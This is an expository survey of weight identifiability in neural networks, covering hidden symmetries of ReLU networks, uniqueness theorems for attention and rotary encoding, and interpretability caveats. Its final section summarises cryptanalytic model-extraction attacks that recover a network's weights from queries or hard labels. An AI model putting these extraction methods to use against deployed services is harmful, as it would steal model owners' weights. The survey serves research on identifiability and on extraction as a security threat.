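The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Written out, it is

n₀n₁ + n₁n₂ + … + n_L·m + m.

A network with layers of 2, 3 and 1 units has 13 parameters: 6 weights and 3 biases in its hidden layer, and 3 weights and 1 bias in its output layer. Subtracting one for each of the 3 hidden neurons gives a maximum functional dimension of 10. For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, a common size for recognising handwritten digits, the maximum is 101,770 − 128 = 101,642. At parameter settings where a network reaches this maximum, rescaling is the only way to make a small change to the weights without changing the function.

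Grillo and Montúfar also show that a network's depth can be inferred from the function it computes. If each fold in a chain bends along the one before it, the network needs at least as many hidden layers as the chain has folds. Therefore, for an open set of weights, no shallower network with generic weights computes the same function, however wide it is.

Requiring widths of at least two is sufficient but not always necessary. The earlier network 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x + 2) has only one input, yet its weights are identifiable. In deeper networks, a layer with a single neuron is an obstacle because all later neurons receive only one varying number, which makes their folds parallel. An observer can see where the folds are but may be unable to tell which neuron produced which. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable weights.

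### How hidden symmetries arise

The open set in the 2026 theorem may be only a tiny part of the parameter space. In polynomial networks, if one generic setting is identifiable, all generic settings are. Grillo and Montúfar show that this fails for ReLU networks, where a single architecture can have both an open set of identifiable settings and an open set of non-identifiable ones. A randomly drawn setting therefore has a positive probability of being either kind.

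Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues showed in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) that functional dimension varies across the parameter space, so it can fall below the architecture's maximum at a given parameter setting. Grigsby and colleagues (2023) describe four mechanisms that produce hidden symmetries, and they present the list as partial.

**Dead neurons.** From the second hidden layer on, a neuron receives only non-negative activations. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, as in ReLU(−a − b − 1), it is never active. The network's output then stays the same under small changes to these weights and any change to the outgoing weights.

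**Idle connections.** Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be active at the same input. If the earlier neuron is off, it transmits zero whatever the weight of the connection. If the later neuron is off, its output is zero whatever it receives. The weight between them can then usually change without affecting the function. Consider

u = ReLU(−x), h = ReLU(x − 1), g = ReLU(u + c·h − 1).

For negative x, h is zero and g = ReLU(−x − 1). Between 0 and 1, both u and h are zero, so g is zero. Above 1, u is zero and g = ReLU(c·(x − 1) − 1), which is zero for every c ≤ 0. The network therefore computes ReLU(−x − 1) for every c ≤ 0. With c = −100, someone who inspects the weights would see h strongly inhibiting g, but the connection doesn't change g's output on any input.

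The claim "h inhibits g" is true for c = −100 and false for c = 0, so it is not an invariant. Ablating h would not reveal any inhibition, because g is already off whenever h is on. Patching does reveal a difference. At x = −3, u is 3, h is 0 and g is 2. Replacing h with its value at x = 2, which is 1, reduces g to zero if c = −100 and leaves it at 2 if c = 0. But no input produces u = 3 and h = 1 together, so the inhibition appears only when someone forces the network into that state.

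A positive c does change the function, because g switches on again at x = 1 + 1/c. For c = 0.01 this happens at x = 101. An observer who tests only inputs between −10 and 10 would therefore find no difference between c = −100 and c = 0.01, although the connection looks inhibitory in the first case and excitatory in the second.

A later ReLU can merge several linear pieces into one and so remove the effect of earlier weights. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) equals ReLU(x − 1). The inner neuron switches on at x = 0, but the outer neuron stays off until x = 1, so the inner switch doesn't affect the output. The inner neuron could equally switch on at x = −2, since ReLU(ReLU(x + 2) − 3) is the same function.

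The activations that reach a neuron may all lie in a flat subset of the space of possible activations, in which case the network's function does not determine that neuron's incoming weights. Suppose two neurons a and b both depend on a single active neuron upstream, and b = 2a wherever the next neuron is active. The next neuron's weights, v on a and w on b, then matter only through the sum v + 2w. Weights of 3 and 0 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 1, so we cannot tell from the function whether the neuron uses b at all.

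The theorems don't establish whether training favours or avoids such settings. Grigsby and colleagues estimated that hidden symmetries become more common with depth in randomly initialised networks.

### Networks with no neuron to spare

Sussmann's theorem shows that in tanh networks with one hidden layer, hidden symmetries arise only from removable neurons. Some of the mechanisms above suggest that ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries even without removable neurons, because a connection can be idle when neither of its ends is removable. An analyst who removed the redundant neurons therefore could not treat the remaining weights as unique. Grillo and Montúfar proved that this problem is not confined to exceptional weights.

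Their theorem covers architectures with at least two hidden layers in which every layer, including the output, has at least two neurons and the last hidden layer has at least four. Each of these architectures has an open set of weight settings that are minimal, meaning that no network with fewer neurons in at least one layer and no more in any other can compute the same function. Yet these settings have continuous hidden symmetries.

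The construction includes two neurons that are active on every input. Let p and q be non-negative activations from the previous layer, and let

s = ReLU(2p + q + 1), t = ReLU(p + 2q + 1).

Both expressions in brackets are always positive, so the ReLU has no effect and the neurons are linear. If the first output is s and the second is t, we can replace s with s′ = ReLU(3p + 3q + 2), which equals s + t, and compute the first output as s′ − t without changing either output. Any positive multiple of t works in place of t, which gives a continuous family of settings. These two neurons therefore have the same extra symmetries as layers with no activation function between them.

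Neither neuron can be removed, because the two outputs depend on p and q in two independent ways and a single neuron could supply only one. But the two networks respond differently to intervention. At p = 1 and q = 0, s is 3 and t is 2. Setting t to zero leaves the first output at 3 in the original network but raises it to 5 in the rewritten one. A researcher who ablates t would conclude that it is irrelevant to the first output in one network and suppresses that output in the other, although both networks compute the same function.

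Always-active neurons can also make the direction of other neurons ambiguous. Reversing a neuron from ReLU(t) to ReLU(−t) changes its contribution by a linear function, and enough always-active neurons can compensate for the change. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that if a layer with generic weights and no removable neurons has as many always-active neurons as inputs, and at least as many outputs as inputs, each of its remaining neurons can be reversed independently. Ten such neurons give 1,024 combinations. The network's function then doesn't determine whether a given one of these neurons fires above or below its threshold.

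Gegenfurtner and colleagues also connect these symmetries to training. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, a measure of the balance between neurons' incoming and outgoing weights stays constant as long as those neurons remain always active. The initial weights therefore limit which members of a fibre training can reach.

### A complete answer for two hidden layers

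Open sets of both kinds leave the practical question unanswered: is a particular network identifiable? Gegenfurtner and colleagues answered it in May 2026 for generic networks with two hidden layers, if the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases matter. The weights fail to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these patterns occurs:

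- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active. Its bias can then move into the bias of the output.
- One first-layer neuron has positive weights to all second-layer neurons, while all other weights and biases in the second layer are negative.

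The last pattern is a new kind of symmetry that neither layer has alone. Reversing one sign in the network at the start of this section produces it:

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The fold at x₁ = 0 is now completely invisible, because g is off along the whole line. It can therefore slide. For every t ≥ −1, the same function is

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t).

The first hidden neuron may switch on at x₁ = 1, 0 or −1000. The point where a neuron switches on is usually invariant in a network with one hidden layer, but it may not be in a network with two.

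With only one neuron in the second layer, as here, there is also an abrupt alternative. The function g also equals

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

The first hidden neuron depends on x₁ alone in one network and on the difference between the inputs in the other. An explanation that assigns each input its own neuron would fit only the first network. If the second layer has two or more neurons, this ambiguity disappears and the fold can only shift position.

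Because the criterion depends only on signs, it gives the share of identifiable settings in any ball centred on zero, where all sign patterns are equally common. With n₁ and n₂ neurons in the two hidden layers, the share works out as

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂ − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁ + 1)).

This is 53 per cent for two layers of two neurons and 99 per cent for two layers of ten. If the first layer has ten neurons and the second has a thousand, it falls to 38 per cent, because each additional neuron adds another chance of an all-positive or all-negative pattern. A single neuron can therefore make a wide network unidentifiable, even if most of the others are well determined. These percentages are for random weights, and training can change the signs.

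The idle connection from the earlier example can't occur in these networks with generic weights. It depended on u and h never being active together. If the first layer is no wider than the input, its neurons can produce every combination of non-negative activations, so any second-layer neuron that is ever active is active together with each first-layer neuron for some input. This guarantee applies to the whole input space, but a connection may still be idle on a limited range of real data.

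The description of the fibres also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two generic networks of this kind compute the same function. The algorithm is hard to extend to networks with a wider first layer, because only some combinations of activations occur there and the number of cases to check may grow exponentially.

Usevich and colleagues could establish finite identifiability for deep polynomial networks by checking consecutive pairs of layers, but this approach can fail for ReLU networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct ReLU networks in which the first two hidden layers are identifiable as a pair, and so are the second and third, but the three together are not. The later pair receives only inputs that the first layer can produce, so a weight that would matter for other inputs may never matter in the full network.

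## Uniqueness theorems for attention layers

Current language models are transformers, which represent a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons then process each token separately. An attention layer has no activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, so the arguments from poles and folds don't apply to it. Its weights affect the output only through products of matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

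### Queries, keys, values and outputs

Let the rows of a matrix X be the tokens, with D numbers each. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn every token into a query and a key, which are shorter vectors with d entries. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. For each token, the softmax function exponentiates its scores and divides them by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The head uses these numbers to average the tokens, then multiplies the result by the value matrix W_V, which reduces it to d entries, and by the output matrix W_O, which restores it to D:

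head(X) = softmax(X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ)·X·W_V·W_O.

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads. (Most models also divide the scores by √d, which makes no difference here.)

Now take any invertible matrix M with d rows and columns, and write M⁻ᵀ for its transposed inverse. Then

(W_Q·M)(W_K·M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ,

so replacing W_Q by W_Q·M and W_K by W_K·M⁻ᵀ leaves every score unchanged. In the same way, an invertible matrix N inserted after W_V cancels against its inverse in front of W_O. A head of width 64 therefore has 4,096 free numbers between query and key and another 4,096 between value and output, whereas a ReLU neuron has a single rescaling factor. In a model with 12 layers of 12 such heads, this adds up to 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, likewise report over 1.1 million for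 a transformer with 110 million parameters, or about one per cent of its weights.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that these insertions and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a multi-head attention layer under three conditions:

- The head width d is no larger than the token width D.
- The four matrices of every head have the highest possible rank, d.
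- No two heads in the same layer have the same product W_Q·W_Kᵀ.

If two layers meet these conditions and produce the same output for every sequence, whatever its length, insertions and a reordering of heads turn one into the other. Randomly drawn weights meet the last two conditions with probability one.

As in Sussmann's proof for tanh networks, subtracting one layer from the other gives a sum that is zero on every input. Tran, Vo and colleagues show that heads with different products W_Q·W_Kᵀ are linearly independent, so each head must cancel against a head in the other layer with the same product. A standard result on matrix factorisation then gives the matrices M and N.

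If two heads share the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, they average the tokens in the same way, and only the sum of their products W_V·W_O matters. The layer's function doesn't determine how that sum is split between the heads, just as a network's function doesn't determine how output weights are split between duplicated tanh neurons. For this reason, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers only heads that have already been merged by summing these products.

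The rank condition also excludes real cases. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with f(x) = a·b·x. When ab is not zero, multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by it connects all settings that compute the same function. When ab = 0, the settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all compute zero, but no such rescaling connects them. Similarly, an attention head whose scores are all zero may have zero queries and arbitrary keys, or zero keys and arbitrary queries.

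The formula omits the causal mask used in language models and the biases used in some models. The mask prevents a token from attending to later ones. It does not make a single layer's weights less identifiable, because the last token still attends to all the others and an observer can move any token to the end. A bias on the keys changes all of a token's scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change, so the bias cannot be identified from the layer's function.

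### What survives an insertion

The products W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O are thus invariants of the layer, apart from the order of the heads, but the four individual matrices are not. So we can describe the layer's function in terms of which tokens score highly against which others, but not in terms of one entry of a query or key.

For example, suppose a head has D = d = 2, and W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. The tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have a score of 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. Inserting the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes the first token's query from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the second token's key from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). Their inner product is still 0, and the other scores don't change either.

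The two versions respond differently to ablation. Setting the first entry of every query to zero leaves the first token's score with the second at 0 in the original head but raises it to 1 in the rewritten one. A researcher could conclude that the first query entry keeps this score at 0, or that it has no role in doing so, depending on which member of the fibre training produced. Each conclusion is faithful to the weights the researcher examined but does not hold for the other version.

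*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) applies the invariance criterion to claims about internal representations in general and treats query-key insertions as one case.

The function thus determines the heads but not the individual query and key coordinates within them, unlike the single tanh neurons in Sussmann's theorem. The d coordinates inside a head can be mixed freely without changing the function.

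Some models reduce this freedom by sharing weights. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own query and output matrices, but the heads in a group share one key matrix and one value matrix. An insertion that changes the shared key matrix must change every query matrix in the group to match. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that each group has one pair of free matrices instead of one pair per head. A layer with 32 heads in eight groups therefore has eight pairs instead of 32.

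### Rotary position encoding

The formula for a head doesn't account for word order, since shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs, so transformers need to encode position. The original design adds a fixed vector to each token, whose entries follow sine and cosine waves. Adding these vectors doesn't change the symmetries, because an observer who knows them can compensate for them when choosing inputs.

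Many recent models instead use rotary position encoding. It groups the entries of every query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in the plane. It then rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score of a token x at position m with a token y at position n becomes

x·W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ·yᵀ,

where R is a rotation that depends only on the distance m − n. An inserted matrix M now has R between itself and its inverse, and M·R·M⁻¹ is generally not R.

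M cancels only if it commutes with the rotations for every distance. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, M can't mix them. Within each pair it must be a block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which rotates and rescales the pair. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that no other query-key insertion cancels. Their conditions resemble those for ordinary attention, except that two heads count as different if their score matrices differ at any distance. They also require these score matrices to be non-zero at every distance.

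For a head of width 64, rotary attention reduces the query-key freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value-output freedom stays at 4,096 because the rotation doesn't come between those matrices. The query-key freedom shrinks because the function of a rotary head determines a separate product W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ for each distance, while that of an ordinary head determines only W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Tran, Bui and colleagues argue that rotary attention can therefore represent more functions with the same number of weights, and they suggest this as one reason for its popularity.

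Rotary encoding justifies some interpretations of queries and keys that would otherwise be unjustified. The insertions it still allows never mix pairs, so each pair's contribution to a score is invariant. A researcher can therefore ask whether a head relies on fast or slow rotations and get the same answer for every generic member of the fibre. Within each pair, the angle between the query and the key and the product of their lengths are also invariant.

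Single entries are still arbitrary. Suppose that, after the positional rotation, a pair of entries is (1, 0) in both one token's query and another token's key. Turning both by a further 45 degrees makes each (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the pair's contribution to the score at 1. Ablating the first entry reduces this contribution to 0 in the original version but to 0.5 in the turned one, while ablating the whole pair reduces it to 0 in both. An experimenter who wants a result that depends only on the function should therefore intervene on whole pairs.

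### Stacks of attention layers

When one attention layer feeds another, the network's function no longer determines the second layer's product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. We can multiply every output of the first layer by the same invertible matrix and adjust the second layer's weights to undo the change. This alters the second layer's W_Q·W_Kᵀ but not the network's function. The function can therefore determine at most the combinations of weights that do not depend on the choice of coordinates between the layers.

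Konda defines such combinations for a stack of single-head layers without causal masking. Write Aᵢ for the product of the query and key matrices in layer i, and merge the layer's value and output matrices into one matrix Vᵢ. With tokens as column vectors, the effective parameters are

Mᵢ = (Vᵢ₋₁···V₁)ᵀ·Aᵢ·(Vᵢ₋₁···V₁) and L = V_D···V₁,

where D now stands for the number of layers. Each Mᵢ expresses a layer's scores in the coordinates of the original input, and L combines all the value maps. Computing the function with these matrices amounts to letting each layer average the tokens and applying all the value maps at the end.

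Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) had already solved a simpler version of the problem in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, for attention without softmax. In this version, the raw scores serve as the attention weights and the network is a polynomial. For stacks of such layers with generic weights, they found the insertions within layers, the changes of coordinates between layers, and one more symmetry, in which doubling a layer's scores and halving its values has no effect.

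Without softmax, the function a head computes also may not determine which of its weights match tokens and which copy from them. Suppose a token x receives from each token y the contribution (q·x)(k·y)(v·y)h, where q and k determine the scores, v determines what the head reads from y, and h is the output direction. Exchanging k and v leaves this contribution unchanged, so a head that selects tokens by k and copies v computes the same function as one that selects by v and copies k. This happens only when the score and value matrices both have rank one, which is exceptional in wider heads.

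Softmax removes both the rescaling and the exchange. Henry and colleagues proved that the function of a single softmax layer determines its score matrix and value matrix exactly, unless the value matrix is zero. They conjectured that the function also determines the effective parameters of deeper stacks with generic weights. They computed the functional dimension of two-layer networks with token widths from 3 to 10, and it matched the conjecture in every case. This supports local uniqueness, but the test can't rule out a distant set of effective parameters with the same function.

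In October 2026 Konda proved the conjecture for every normaliser that is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. A normaliser is the function that turns scores into weights before the division by their total, and for softmax it is the exponential. The theorem for softmax has two conditions:

- The combined value map L is not zero.
- For every layer before the last, the symmetric part of the score matrix, (Mᵢ + Mᵢᵀ)/2, is not zero.

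Any other stack of the same depth that computes the same function near the zero input then has the same L and the same score matrices. The other stack need not meet the conditions, which makes this theorem stronger than the ReLU theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues. The exceptional weights satisfy polynomial equations and have measure zero for any layer widths. Unlike the theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues, this theorem needs only one sequence length, which can be as short as two tokens.

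The proof first makes all tokens equal to some vector m. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every layer returns m and the output is Lm, which determines L. Next, it moves two tokens slightly apart, to m + εz and m − εz. One softmax layer turns them into

m + εz·tanh(ε(m ± εz)ᵀMz).

For small ε, the mean of the two tokens moves by about ε²(mᵀMz)z, while half the gap between them shrinks from εz to about ε³(zᵀMz)z. The second layer therefore receives tokens about ε³ apart and moves the mean by an amount of order (ε³)² = ε⁶, and the third layer moves it by an amount of order ε¹⁸.

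This separates the layers, because the ε² term of the output depends only on the first score matrix and determines it. An observer who knows the first layer can subtract its entire contribution to the mean, and the lowest remaining power of ε then comes from the second layer alone. Repeating the subtraction recovers every score matrix in turn.

The case of non-analytic normalisers is still open. Konda gives an example of a smooth normaliser for which the scores don't affect any coefficient of the output's power series at zero, so this proof doesn't extend directly to that case.

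### When one layer hides the next

The condition on symmetric parts prevents the gap between tokens from disappearing. A matrix is skew if its transpose equals its negative, and then zᵀMz = 0 for every z. With two tokens m + z and m − z, a softmax layer with a skew score matrix returns

m + z·tanh(mᵀMz)

for both of them. For example, let M have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and let the tokens be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each token gives a weight of 0.88 to (1, 1) and 0.12 to (1, −1), so both outputs are (1, 0.76).

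Konda considers a stack of three softmax layers with two tokens, in which the second score matrix is skew-symmetric and the first has a non-zero symmetric part. The third layer then always receives two identical tokens. Their weighted average is the same for any attention weights, so the third score matrix can be anything. The stack's function still determines L and the first two score matrices, because the position of the merged tokens depends on them.

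The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine even whether the third layer's score matrix is zero. In one member of the fibre, the third layer weights all tokens equally, while in another it weights some much more heavily than others. Reading the weights reveals the difference. Patching can reveal it too, if the experimenter overwrites one of the two tokens entering the third layer so that they differ. But no two-token input produces that state, so the experiment tests an unequal weighting that never occurs on such inputs, as with the idle connection in a ReLU network.

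Exact collapse of this kind is rare because it requires an exactly skew score matrix and only two tokens. With three or more tokens that don't lie on a line, a non-zero skew matrix can preserve differences between them. A softmax layer then merges all its inputs only if its score matrix is zero. Konda gives a complete answer for two softmax layers and at least three tokens. If L and the first score matrix are both non-zero, the function determines everything. The case of deeper stacks that mix skew and other matrices remains open.

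### Identifiable in theory, invisible in practice

The shrinking gaps that separate the layers in Konda's proof also make the later layers hard to observe. Suppose each token is a single number, all score matrices are 1, and the two tokens are 1.1 and 0.9, so ε = 0.1. The table shows roughly how far each layer moves the mean, and the lowest degree at which its scores affect the Taylor series of the output around zero.

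| Layer | Power of ε | Shift of the mean | Taylor degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁻² | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 |
| 3 | 18 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 19 |
| 4 | 54 | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 55 |

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic has about 16 significant digits, so the third layer's effect would already be lost to rounding. The Taylor degrees are one higher than the powers of ε because they also count the factor m. Konda proved that these degrees are sharp. In a four-layer network, all the derivatives at zero up to degree 54 together give no information about the last score matrix, but adding those of degree 55 determines it.

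Konda also measured how strongly small weight changes affect the output when the query and key matrices are small. If both matrices have size t, the effect of changing a layer's query and key weights shrinks in proportion to t, t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³ in the first four layers, respectively. In a four-layer network with t = 0.02, the weakest effect was 3.86 × 10⁻⁹², calculated to 110 digits.

A three-layer example shows how this can mislead an analyst. The network has 96 weights, but insertions and changes of coordinates make 44 dimensions redundant, so its functional dimension is 52. A standard double-precision calculation, which treats very small effects as zero, gave only 40. The twelve missing dimensions are the query and key weights of the last layer, and a calculation with 120 digits resolved them all. When a change in the weights has a very small measured effect, it may therefore be a true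 symmetry, or it may change the function too little to detect.

A small amount of noise can make the estimate of a weight useless, even if the exact function determines that weight uniquely. In another test, Konda assumed that every weight was known except one in the last layer, then estimated that weight from a noisy output. The typical error was 0.5 per cent when the standard deviation of the noise was 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 131 per cent when it was 1.57 × 10⁻⁷.

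These results concern inputs close to zero, tokens close together and small query and key matrices. Other inputs can be far more informative. If the two tokens in the example are 1 and −1, half the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.76, 0.40 and 0.06 over three layers. Setting the third score matrix to zero would reduce the 0.06 to zero, a measurable change. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which can counteract the shrinking. Konda leaves open how often trained networks have such weak sensitivity.

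### From attention layers to whole transformers

A full transformer also has layers of ordinary neurons, normalisation steps that rescale each token, and residual connections that add every layer's output to a running total called the residual stream. No theorem yet describes all the symmetries of this combination. Tran, Vo and colleagues list symmetries for a block with attention, ReLU neurons and normalisation, but don't prove the list is complete. Tran, Bui and colleagues said in 2026 that they knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of deep models.

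Wang and Wang conclude that the only symmetries of complete models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA are the insertions and head reorderings of each layer, with only the smaller set of insertions allowed in models that use rotary encoding. In tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, these changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes outside the set caused large errors. The tests confirm that the listed symmetries work, but they can't rule out further ones because they covered only some of the other possible changes.

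Transformers that use RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, have a further symmetry. RMSNorm divides each token vector by its root-mean-square size, which doesn't change when the vector is rotated. One can therefore rotate the entire residual stream if one also applies the same rotation to the token embeddings and undoes it wherever a layer reads from the stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this symmetry to align separately trained models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, so that the same symmetry applies.

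A rotation G of the residual stream turns the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ into Gᵀ·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·G. The symmetries on Wang and Wang's list only preserve or reorder these products, so the list can be complete only if the coordinates of the stream are held fixed. The entries of W_Q·W_Kᵀ are therefore not invariants of a whole transformer, even though the product is an invariant of a single layer. Multiplying the product on both sides by the embeddings of two vocabulary items gives a score between those items that the rotation doesn't change. In an explanation, a claim that a first-layer head matches one word with another can therefore hold regardless of the rotation, unlike a claim about a coordinate of the stream.

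Residual connections leave less freedom in some other architectures. In the polynomial residual networks of Dahlgren and colleagues, they remove the reordering of neurons and, when the activation is a power, the continuous rescaling as well, so that at most sign changes remain. Those networks have fixed input coordinates, whereas a transformer learns its embeddings and can absorb a rotation of the residual stream into them.

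*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that in stacks of multi-head attention layers, generic weights are identifiable if each query returns the output of every layer for every token. This reduces the problem to identifying one layer at a time, but it assumes access to internal activations, which the network's input-output function does not provide.

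## Recovering weights from queries

A uniqueness theorem guarantees that only one set of weights, up to the standard symmetries, fits a function, but it rarely provides a practical way to find those weights. Recovery algorithms try to find them by querying a network and rebuilding its weights from the outputs. Researchers then compare the rebuilt weights with the originals.

A match between the recovered and true weights is strong evidence, but not proof, that the function determined the weights. Suppose a hidden symmetry links the true weights θ to different weights η that compute the same function. The algorithm would receive identical answers from both networks and return the same weights for both, so it would be wrong about at least one. If such alternatives were common, an algorithm would need luck to keep returning the weights that training produced.

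### From folds to weights

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gave the first algorithm to recover any weights of a ReLU network with more than one hidden layer. The algorithm uses the folds, the surfaces in input space where neurons switch on or off.

1. **Find changes of slope.** The algorithm evaluates the network at points along a line. Where the slope is the same on both sides of a point, it drops the point, and elsewhere it adds more points nearby. The list closes in on the places where the slope changes.
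2. **Fit the folds.** Around each of these places, it finds more points on the same fold and fits a flat surface through them by linear regression.
3. **Assign folds to layers.** It then checks distant points on that surface. If the slope changes there too, the fold is straight and belongs to the first hidden layer. Otherwise the fold has bent, and the algorithm sets it aside for later.
4. **Solve for the first layer.** The equation of a straight fold gives one neuron's incoming weights and bias, up to a common factor of unknown size and sign.
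5. **Go deeper.** The algorithm follows each remaining fold to where it crosses the folds it already knows. The sharpness of each bend gives the weight between the two neurons, and the bends together settle the signs left open in the layer before.

The size of the common factor doesn't matter, but its sign does, and the sign can't be determined from the fold or the change of slope across it. For example, crossing the fold of 5·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) in one direction changes the slope by 10 along x₁ and −15 along x₂. Reversing all the signs inside the brackets leaves these changes the same, so they determine only the ratio of the incoming weights.

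Rolnick and Körding tested random networks and networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers, and also the second layer of those with two. The algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights because the folds of the two neurons joined by the weight never crossed. In some of these cases the connection is idle, so no algorithm could have found its weight.

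### Recovery as codebreaking

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared recovering weights to finding the secret key of a cipher. Their method directly measures how the slope changes at a fold, as in the example above. It assumes that the observer knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The table gives results from their comparison with the earlier algorithm.

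| Layer widths | Queries | Largest weight error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 4.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Rolnick and Körding |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Carlini and colleagues |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | Carlini and colleagues |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 370,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | Carlini and colleagues |
| 784, 128, 1 | 3 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | Carlini and colleagues |

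On a network with widths 10, 20, 20 and 1, the earlier algorithm failed in ten attempts, while the new method needed about 140,000 queries.

Deeper networks are harder to recover because the method uses the layers it has already recovered to calculate the next layer's input. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make it impossible to recover the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refined each layer before moving on, which doubled the number of correct binary digits.

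The other obstacle was finding each neuron's sign. In general, the 2020 method had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with faster methods, chiefly a statistical test. Near a neuron's fold, a small change of input affects the output through that neuron only if the change is towards the active side. The test finds the active side by comparing the effects of changes in both directions at many inputs. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights, it gave the signs in all but the first and last hidden layers, and systems of linear equations gave the rest. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

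That experiment assumed the weights were known except for the signs. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that methods for finding those weights had not got past about the third hidden layer. They identified two causes. Some systems of equations had too few independent equations, and the method treated folds from deeper layers as folds of the layer under attack. After correcting both, they recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone.

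The largest of these networks had 3,072 input dimensions and eight neurons in each hidden layer. With about 930 million queries, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9 per cent of the weights that affect its output. This percentage is misleading because most of the weights are in the first layer, which is easy to recover. In some later layers they recovered about 90 per cent, and the output depended entirely on recovered weights for only 73 per cent of inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, recovery broke down at the seventh hidden layer. Rounding errors remain the main limit on recovery.

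The weights they missed fall into three groups:

- **Idle weights** connect two neurons that are never active together on the inputs searched. Each network had about 100 or more, roughly as many as one or two of its hidden layers contain.
- **Unreachable weights** do affect the output, but the later neuron's fold lies entirely where the earlier neuron is off. A method based on folds therefore gets no information about them. No network had more than eight.
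- **Query-intensive weights** need a larger search. Doubling the number of fold points reduced them from 11 to 5 in one network and from 25 to 7 in another.

Only the idle weights are unidentifiable on the inputs searched. The outputs depend on the other weights, so a better method or more queries might recover them.

### Labels and rounded outputs

Many services return only the most likely class instead of numerical scores. The boundary between two classes still bends where it meets a fold, so the labels alone carry some information about the neurons. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports using this information for the first recovery of functionally equivalent ReLU networks from labels. The networks had up to 100,000 weights.

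Later work suggested that the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this depends on how often neurons switch. In the 20-layer networks they trained on images, some neurons in deeper layers were on for almost every input, and the chance of finding one of them off shrank exponentially with depth. Finding the fold where such a neuron switches would take exponentially many queries, and a neuron that is always on has no fold.

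Ignoring an always-active neuron causes errors in later layers, so Ito and colleagues use the folds of the next layer to recover the neuron's effect on that layer. The resulting network gives the same labels as the original as long as the neuron stays on, but its neurons and weights need not match the original's.

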